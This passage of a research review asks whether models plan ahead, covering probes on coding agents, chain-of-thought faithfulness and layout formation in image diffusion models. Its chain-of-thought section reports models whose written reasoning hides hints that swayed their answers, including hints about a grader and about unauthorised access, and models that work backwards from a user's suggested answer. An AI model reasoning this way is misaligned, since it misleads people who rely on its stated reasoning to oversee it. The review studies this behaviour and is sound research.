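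Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the outcome of edits that the agent had not yet made. The probes beat chance up to about 25 steps ahead, a distance the researchers call the latent programming horizon. Each step can involve many tokens, so this is much further than any horizon discussed so far. According to a blog post about the study, *Latent Programming Horizons* (2026), the data came from 22,714 runs by two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the AUC fell from about 0.80 for the current edit to about 0.58 at 25 steps. At that distance, the probe ranks a working program above a faulty one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

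These results are correlational, and the agent may have no representation of its future edits. Some bugs are easier to fix than others, so a hidden state at step 5 that reflects an easy bug can predict working code at step 30 even if the agent hasn't planned the edits in between. A program that passes its tests now will also often pass them a few edits later. And the agent has usually run some tests already, so a probe may be picking up their results from the text.

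The probes also worked on a second set of programming tasks without retraining, so they are unlikely to have memorised particular projects. They could still be detecting how difficult a task is, because both sets contain easy and hard bugs. A stricter test would be whether the probe can predict early on which of several attempts at the same bug will succeed. To learn whether the hidden state affects the later edits, researchers would still have to change it and see whether the edits change too.

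One attempt at such an intervention found almost no effect. *The Lever Is Late* (2026), a self-published preprint by OpenInterpretability, studies coding agents that keep working without declaring a task finished. A linear probe could detect from the hidden states whether the agent treated the task as done, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.91. Yet fixing the corresponding feature changed the probability of finishing by only 0.1 percentage points, and adding signals to the hidden state did not make the agents stop. The preprint locates control over stopping in a late block of layers, close to where the model chooses its next action.

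## Answers settled before the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to do this at length. A model may already have an answer when it starts writing and produce steps that lead to it, even though the text reads as though it is still working the answer out. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this post-hoc reasoning. It would be backward planning on a larger scale than in a couplet, because the answer would shape whole sentences written before it.

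### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The earliest evidence came from models' behaviour. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts in 2023, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

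Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints for a given question all pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

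| What the hint claims | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which began with a search for phrases such as "professor believes", put the figure for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues from other grounds could count as an acknowledgement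 under the search but not under the judge's test.

These experiments show that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, but they do not show when that cause took effect. If the model does not mention the hint, it may have adopted the answer first and found reasons for it afterwards, but the hint could also have biased each step slightly or affected only the final choice. A model that does acknowledge the hint could still have settled on the professor's answer at once.

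### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how a hint influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it had no calculator and could not work out the cosine directly. The user claimed to have done the problem by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces 4 when multiplied by 5.

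In the graph for this intermediate value, features for "4" came from the user's suggestion. Features for "5" came from the problem and from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Together they activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which activated features that promote "8" as the next digit. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to a value that would lead to it.

Suppressing the division features, or those that promote "8", made the model less likely to write a value beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for "4" or "5" also moved it away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new number. This check is important because the true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so a rough calculation could also have given 0.8.

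The model did not always follow the user. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64.

In the cosine problem, the final answer determined an earlier step, as backward planning requires. But the model did not have to choose or store that answer, because the user's suggested answer, "4", was still in the prompt when the model wrote the intermediate value. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion. Like the couplet, this case was selected, so it doesn't show how often the model works backwards.

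### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues looked for early answers to questions that contained no hint. They gave four kinds of question, each with two possible answers, to five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the hidden states at the colon. They subtracted the average state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers to get a direction, then scored each new question by how closely its hidden state matched that direction.

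Their results for Gemma 2 9B show how the early signal relates to the benefit of reasoning:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

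The probe was most accurate on the two tasks where reasoning made almost no difference, and least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Across the five models, its AUC was 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction and 0.81 to 1.00 on the other tasks.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote. Adding it changed more answers than adding random directions of the same length. The random directions still changed up to about half the answers, as we would expect if they reduced the model to guessing between two options.

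After a successful edit, the reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. In one case, the model supported a wrong conclusion about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

The edit continued at every token, including those of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. That would explain the true premises followed by a wrong conclusion. It explains the claim about Messi less well, because the model wrote that claim before its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether they changed a choice made before the reasoning. Editing only the colon would test that better.

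### Early decisions in reasoning models

Reasoning models might depend more on what they write, since their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Cox and colleagues tested one and had some success decoding its answers early, but little success changing them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different decision, whether to call an external tool such as a weather service.

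Linear probes trained on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning. The best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL. About 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, the AUC fell, but it rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in more than 80 per cent of cases.

As with Dong and colleagues' probes, some of this accuracy may come from reading the prompt, which here lists the available tools. The steering experiments are therefore more informative. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from the hidden states just before the reasoning, and applied it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the greatest strength, it changed these shares of decisions, with 100 examples in each direction:

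| Model and test | From using a tool to not using one | From not using a tool to using one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions. When steering made a model call a tool, the reasoning usually justified the call. When asked to play a children's song, Qwen3-4B originally wrote that its only tool was for setting the volume. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that setting the volume to 100 must be the correct action.

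The written reasoning may have contributed to these changes. Qwen3-4B was less responsive to the same vector with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, the edit made it call a tool in 29 per cent of cases with reasoning off, compared with 62 per cent with it on. We would expect a smaller difference if the decision were already fixed before the reasoning. Reasoning may strengthen an initial leaning by adding text that supports it, although the vector also has more tokens to act on in a longer response.

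### From easy questions to hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at points throughout their reasoning. The first was a probe that combined hidden states from all the tokens so far. The second was to stop the model and make it answer immediately. The third was a separate language model that read only the text written so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

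On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the text showed which answer the model would choose. In 215 of 522 passages by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The probe and the text reader improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a moderate difference remained for GPT-OSS.

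Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was accurate almost immediately. The probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, perhaps because the smaller model has to work out answers that the larger one can recall.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) edited the hidden states, which Boppana and colleagues did not do. It removed the direction for the answer token at four depths in the network. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, this turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in up to 23 per cent of cases. On a logic task, the figure was up to 38 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 55 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version. In the largest model, the effect peaked in the late layers,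 where removing a token's direction may simply stop the model from writing that token.

### The next option named or the final answer

Probes applied during the reasoning can also give a false sign of an early decision. A model often discusses several options, and just before it names one, its hidden state has to contain that name. If that option happens to be the final answer, a probe can detect it even if the model has not yet chosen it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial logic puzzles with several possible answers. They used only correct solutions in which the model named a wrong option before the right one, and trained separate probes just before that wrong option appeared.

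In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the option about to be named in 96.6 per cent of cases, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. The other identified the final answer in 22.1 per cent of cases, barely above the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Han and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy just before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion. It was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer, 39 per cent at four tokens and 86 per cent at one.

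The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, and the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option named. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they cannot tell which change caused the reversal. But the result fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to MMLU questions are often available early. Cox and colleagues' probes read the hidden state before any reasoning, so the problem doesn't affect them.

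The puzzles are good evidence that written steps can produce an answer the model did not have before. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8 per cent of them right when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1 per cent after writing its reasoning.

### Changing the written steps

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when the reasoning stops affecting the answer. They cut each passage after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence most:

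$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.15, 0.20, 0.92 and 0.95 after each of four successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. In the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually settled the answer. The boundary came after 43 to 68 per cent of the reasoning in this model, depending on the task, but after 13 to 23 per cent in Gemma 4 26B. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so these figures do not cover the cases where an early answer is most likely.

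They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning about difficult mathematics problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50 per cent, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers removed everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier numbers, which left the model no later text in which to correct the errors. The later steps also had some effect, since changing half their numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. Even so, the sharp fall to 61 per cent shows that the model was using the numbers it had written.

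A model can also change an answer it had before it began reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning for correctly answered questions with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. But when they inserted misleading reasoning into the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half its answers, even though the probe had predicted these models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Boppana and colleagues describe a natural example, in which DeepSeek-R1 was about 90 per cent confident of an answer that would be right in Python 2. It then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

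Written reasoning therefore contributes most to the answer when the model needs intermediate results to find it, as in the logic puzzles and the harder mathematics problems. The model is more likely to choose an answer before writing its reasoning when it can recall the answer, or when the prompt supplies one that it cannot check. Even then, the early choice is often provisional, because the model processes its reasoning as it writes and can change its answer as a result.

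## Layout before detail in image diffusion models

An image diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step and can revise any part of it until the end, whereas a language model cannot change a token once it is part of the text. In practice, the positions of the main objects in an image usually become fixed long before their textures do. The model may be planning the layout first, but its training method could produce the same order without any plan.

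### From noise to a picture

During training, the software takes a picture $\mathbf{x}_0$ and mixes it with noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, which has a separate random value for each pixel. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the standard mixture as

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon} + \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0$$

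The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 1 when the picture is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the step $t$ and usually a text prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

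From the predicted noise $\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$, the software can estimate the clean picture, then mix that estimate with a little less noise than before:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_0 = \frac{\mathbf{x}_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$$

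Suppose a pixel has the value 1, its noise is 0.5 and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.36. The noisy value is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. If the network correctly predicts the noise as 0.5, the estimate of the clean pixel is $(1.0 - 0.4)/0.6 = 1$. If $\bar{\alpha}$ is 0.64 at the next step, the new noisy value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$.

To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeats this step, often 20 to 50 times. At first, a huge number of pictures are compatible with the noise. The prediction with the lowest squared error corresponds to their average, so the first estimates are shapeless blurs.

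The prompt enters through attention, which lets each location in the picture draw on the words. To strengthen its influence, the software usually runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, give the combined prediction as

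$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,t,c) + \omega\,\big(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,t,c) - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

and set the strength $\omega$ to 7.5.

Only the partly denoised picture carries over from one step to the next. The network's activations are discarded, whereas a language model keeps its hidden states for earlier tokens. If the network computes a layout at one step, the picture must contain some trace of it, or the network has to compute it again at the next step.

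The update above also adds no new randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the result. The final layout is therefore predictable in principle before the first step, but as in the counting example, predictability alone does not make it a plan. We also need to know when the network represents the layout and whether it uses that representation.

### Finding objects during the first step

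Researchers had already found structure in the early steps. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) reports that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes could recover depth and the main object from activations in these steps. Others used attention maps to find where each word of the prompt takes effect, and edited those maps to control objects. Kwon and colleagues edited the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the network, and found directions that kept their meaning across steps.

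Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which researchers also apply to language models, to look for many concepts at once in Stable Diffusion v1.4. This model denoises a compressed version of the picture and converts it to pixels at the end. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry information from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, bypassing the bottleneck between them.

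At the bottleneck, the grid has 8 × 8 locations with 1,280 numbers each. The autoencoder takes one location at a time. More precisely, it takes $\mathbf{x}$, the change that a layer attending to the prompt makes there, and rebuilds it from a few features:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}))\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

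ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 10 or 20 largest of the 5,120 features. Because the autoencoder treats each location separately, every feature has a map of where in the picture it is active. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. At the bottleneck, the autoencoders captured only 50 to 63 per cent of the variation in the activations.

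To label the features, the researchers generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and had other vision models outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if its active region matched the object's outline well enough. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

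Two 10-square regions that share 4 squares cover 16 squares in total, so their IoU is 4/16, or 0.25. The threshold for a label was 0.5.

The researchers could then predict a layout from a single step. At each location, they took the most active features and averaged the word vectors of their labels. They compared this average with the word vector for each noun in the prompt and marked the locations where the two were similar enough. For a prompt about men walking on a dirt road with palm trees behind them, this gives rough outlines of the men, the road and the trees.

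They tested the method on 5,000 new prompts. Using bottleneck activations from the first step, taken before the network had finished its first prediction, the method reached an average IoU of about 0.26. If the predicted and actual regions were equal in size, they would share about 41 per cent of their area. The estimated picture at that step shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose by the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the outlines used for scoring were often less accurate than the late predictions. In one picture of a church, the outline predicted at the last step correctly left out the doors and windows, which by then had more specific features of their own.

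An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Photographs tend to have the sky at the top and the main subject near the centre, so a program given only the nouns would also get some overlap. On the other hand, the bottleneck's coarse grid limits how accurate an outline can be, and a layer with a finer grid did better. The researchers also recovered a coarse layout at the first step from the run with the empty prompt. The network receives only noise in that run, so if the overlap is more than chance, some of the layout must come from the noise.

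### Moving objects and changing style

Tinaz and colleagues next edited the activations during one stage of the process at a time. On a scale where $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), the early stage lasted from 1 to 0.6, the middle stage from 0.6 to 0.2, and the late stage from 0.2 to 0.

For localised edits, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the activation at location $(i,j)$, $S$ is the chosen quarter and $\mathbf{f}_c$ are the directions of the features for that object, the edit is

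$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{inside } S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{outside } S\end{cases}$$

They scaled the strength $\beta$ to the size of the activations at each location. They tested ten common objects, such as a dog, a book and an apple, with all four quarters of the image as targets. A separate vision model judged where the object's centre was. By chance, it would be in the target quarter 25 per cent of the time.

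For global edits, the researchers added one feature's direction everywhere, using features that represented a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings. An edit counted as successful if a model that compares pictures with text scored the edited picture as closer to the target concept than the original was. They also measured how much the whole picture had changed, on a scale where 0 means no visible difference.

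| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the target style | Overall change from global edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

(The text of the paper swaps the early and late success rates for style. These figures follow its table.)

Early global edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Middle-stage edits changed the style and left the objects in place. Late edits changed only small details of texture. The late edits had a 78 per cent success rate, but the measure counts any increase in similarity as a success, however slight. Their average increase was only 0.006, compared with 0.021 in the middle stage.

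In one test at the middle stage of generation, the researchers tried to move a large book into the top left quarter of the image. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in that quarter turned into a second book. Apparently, the model could still change what an object was after its position was fixed.

Differences in edit strength and stage length make the results in the table harder to compare across stages. The localised edits had a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. Tinaz and colleagues say that early edits need to be very strong because information bypasses them through the skip connections and the run with the empty prompt. A stronger middle-stage edit might have moved more objects, though edits at 400 already distorted the pictures. The late stage was also half as long as the others, which gave its edits less time to work.

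Even with these reservations, the results show an unusually clear difference between decoding the layout from an activation and controlling the layout by editing that activation. Edits could change the layout at the first step, when it was hardest to decode, but not at the end, when it was easiest to decode. A late activation contains the layout because the layout is already visible in the picture the network receives. Editing the activation barely changes that picture, so the objects are still in the same places when the next step begins. High decoding accuracy at a late step is therefore not evidence of planning, just as it would not be evidence of planning if a probe detected a couplet's rhyme at its last word.

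The early edits show that activations can determine the layout, but not that the model's own early representation does so. The researchers supplied the layout themselves, as in the experiment that injected "green" into a couplet. A better test would be to swap first-step activations between two runs with the same prompt but different noise. If the objects moved to the other run's positions, the model would be using the layout information the autoencoder found. If they did not, the model may work out the layout again from the noise at the next step.

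### Transformer-based models

Many newer image models replace the U-Net with a transformer, which treats small patches of the picture as tokens. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar results in transformers, and note that these would avoid the leak through the U-Net's skip connections. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) found that representations in these models also become more detailed in deeper layers and as the noise decreases.

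Yamamoto and colleagues studied one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by training a language model to answer questions about its activations. They generated 500,000 pictures and trained the language model on about 2.5 million questions, using activations from steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Some questions were about details the prompt did not specify. If the prompt was only "capital letter a", for example, the question might be what colour the letter would be.

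The language model answered more accurately than a vision model that saw the estimated picture from the same step, especially at step 6. It did much worse when given activations from a different picture or none at all, so it was not just guessing from the question. But some of its advantage may come from training rather than from extra information in the activations, because it had been trained on this kind of activation, while the vision model had no special training on blurred estimates.

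For details outside the prompt, answers about the placement of objects, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as accurate at step 6 as at step 21. Answers about textures, clothing, hair and colours improved a great deal between those steps, and answers about the number of objects improved mainly after step 13. As Yamamoto and colleagues point out, a wrong answer at an early step may mean only that their method failed to extract the information.

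The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that affect a given property, such as the colour of a door or whether a picture looks like an oil painting. They scored 1,375 components at step 6 by how much each affected the language model's answer. When they replaced the outputs of the top 32 with those from a second picture, the final picture took on the second picture's property in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for random components. This shows that the scores identify components the model uses. But because the researchers replaced the outputs at every step, the result doesn't show that the model settles these properties by step 6.

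A simpler test doesn't require access to activations. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt partway through generation, for instance from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a second model to check whether the person in the finished picture looked old. They made the change at different steps to find the last point at which a new concept still had an even chance of appearing. They did this for about 800 combinations of concept and setting in five models, three of them transformers.

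The prompt had to change early to affect the season, weather, time of day, colour or style. A later change could still affect age and gender, and an even later one could affect accessories. On the scale from 1 to 0, the even-chance point for accessories was 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.41 in the older SDXL, a U-Net model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally fixed these attributes earlier than the other three models. Both are transformers, but so is PixArt-alpha, which did not share this tendency. Sammani and colleagues attribute the difference to rectified flow, the method the two models use to remove noise.

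The result for style seems to conflict with that of Tinaz and colleagues, who changed style most effectively in the middle of generation. But the two interventions last for different lengths of time. A new prompt stays in force until the end, so an early change gives the model many steps to apply the style. The early edits by Tinaz and colleagues stopped at 0.6, after which the model continued with the original prompt and could remove the style again. The studies also have different standards of success, so a slight shift towards a cartoon look counts in one but might not be enough for the judge in the other. Style may therefore need support over many steps rather than being set at a single one.

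### Layout in the starting noise

If the first-step layout comes partly from the noise, the same noise should produce similar layouts for different prompts. *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) found this effect by reusing seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. The researchers ran each of eight seeds with 64 prompts for four objects of various kinds against various backgrounds. Attention maps showed that objects tended to appear in areas of the picture particular to each seed, both in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a U-Net, and in PixArt-alpha, which uses a transformer.

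Some of these layouts suit a prompt better than others. A seed that tends to divide the picture into quarters makes it easier to draw four separate objects, while one that crowds objects into a small area often leaves some out. Li and colleagues made 480 pictures with each of five seeds, all from prompts that asked for four objects. The share of pictures with the right number of objects ranged from 28.3 to 41.0 per cent. With new kinds of object, the best seed produced the right number in 38.3 per cent of pictures and the worst in 17.5 per cent.

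Here the model seems to be fitting the prompt to a layout supplied by chance more than choosing a layout to suit the prompt. If it reliably made room for four objects, the seed would matter less. The prompt still has some control. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) used noise adjusted to contain a clear layout. Pictures kept that layout when the prompt was similar to the original one, but when the prompt asked for a laptop instead of an animal, the pictures could depart from the layout under strong guidance.

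The starting noise may influence the layout because of how the network is trained. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) observes that even very noisy training pictures retain faint traces of their broad shapes. The network therefore learns to treat a slightly brighter area in the noise as a possible object. Pure noise also contains slightly brighter areas by chance, and the network cannot distinguish them from real traces. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this by building the starting noise from a collage of objects in the desired positions.

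### Why coarse structure comes first

The main objection to calling any of this planning is that noise hides fine detail before broad shapes, so a model that learns to reverse the process must restore the broad shapes first. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen et al., 2022) made this argument early on, and *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) explains it in detail.

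Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency patterns capture broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, while high-frequency patterns capture changes over a few pixels, such as fur or the edge of a leaf. In natural images, power falls steeply with frequency $f$, roughly as $1/f^2$. Random noise has the same power at every frequency, so a given amount of noise hides the weak, fine patterns and leaves the strong, broad ones visible.

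Dieleman counts a pattern as detectable if it has more power than the noise. In rectified flow, the noisy picture is $(1-t)\,\mathbf{x}_0 + t\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. If the noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ has a power of 1, a pattern with power $P(f)$ is detectable when

$$P(f) > \left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^2$$

Suppose that $P(f) = 400/f^2$, where $f$ is the number of waves across the picture. A pattern is then detectable when $f < 20(1-t)/t$.

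| $t$ | Relative noise power | Finest detectable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 361 | 1 wave across the picture |
| 0.9 | 81 | 2 waves |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5 waves |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 waves |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 80 waves |

At $t = 0.9$, the network can detect whether the left half is darker than the right, but not whether an animal has stripes. An 8 × 8 grid like the one at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion can represent at most four waves in each direction. In this example, all patterns that broad are detectable by $t = 0.83$, which helps explain why the layout is nearly final by the middle of the process.

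The cut-off is gradual, and it holds on average over many images, not for every picture. It also depends on the data. Dieleman found that sound recordings have most power at intermediate frequencies, so noise does not remove their frequencies in order from high to low. Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the picture, whose frequencies may not follow the same rule as those of pixels.

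The training loss may add to the effect. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectrum Matching* that when a model works directly on pixels, a squared-error loss biases it towards low and middle frequencies.

Falck and colleagues tested whether the order is necessary. If $C_i$ is the power of frequency $i$ in the training pictures, its signal-to-noise ratio under ordinary noise is

$$s_t(i) = \frac{\bar{\alpha}_t\,C_i}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$$

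They made the noise at each frequency proportional to $C_i$, which cancels $C_i$ out of the ratio, so all frequencies disappear at the same rate. In the example above, the noise would be 400 times as strong at one wave across the picture as at twenty.

Models trained this way generated broad shapes and fine detail together. The order in which a model generates frequencies therefore depends on how the noise removes them.

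The pictures were also about as good. Falck and colleagues used a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. They ran two comparisons in which the average amount of noise at each step was the same for both methods. With 1,000 steps, the scores were:

| Training pictures | First comparison: ordinary noise | First comparison: equal-rate noise | Second comparison: ordinary noise | Second comparison: equal-rate noise |
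|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 17.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Churches (LSUN) | 23.2 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 24.1 |

The equal-rate models did as well or better in the first comparison, but clearly worse on faces and churches in the second. Coarse-to-fine generation may therefore help under some conditions, but models can produce reasonable pictures without it. The models tested were small U-Nets that did not use prompts, and Falck and colleagues did not measure when the positions of objects became fixed during generation.

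### What would show a plan

Much of the evidence fits the frequency explanation. Layout and lighting, which are broad patterns, become readable earlier than textures, which are fine patterns. But the colour of a large object is also a broad pattern, and Yamamoto and colleagues could read colours much better at later steps. Some of the colours they asked about may have belonged to small objects, or their method may have missed early signs of colour.

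The layout information at the first step needs a different explanation, since almost no real pattern is detectable there. It could come from accidental patterns in the noise. To test whether the activations add anything, researchers could train an equally capable decoder on the noise and the prompt alone. Even if a decoder trained on the activations did better, the activations might only make the same information easier to extract, so researchers would still have to edit them to show that the model uses it.

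A fine detail that the model settles early would be stronger evidence of planning, because the frequency explanation predicts that fine details settle late. Yamamoto and colleagues give examples where their method correctly reported details at step 6 that were still blurred or missing in the estimated picture. If an edit at that step alone changed such a detail but not the broad shapes, the model would have settled the detail while noise still hid it, which would be equivalent to planning a rhyme word in advance.

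In an image model, the equivalent of backward planning would be a layout that makes room for a detail still to come. Sammani and colleagues found that a cat could appear in a living room even if it was added to the prompt late in generation, but a horse had to be added much earlier. This may be a sign of planning, if the model arranges the room differently to fit a horse. But a horse is also larger than a cat and rarer indoors, and either fact could explain why it needs more steps. A small object that requires an unusual arrangement around it would be a better test.

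Researchers could also repeat the layout experiments on a model trained with Falck and colleagues' equal-rate noise, which doesn't give the model broad patterns before fine ones. If objects still took their positions before their details became fixed, something other than the noise would have to cause that order, and a plan would be a more plausible explanation.

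## Models built to settle structure first

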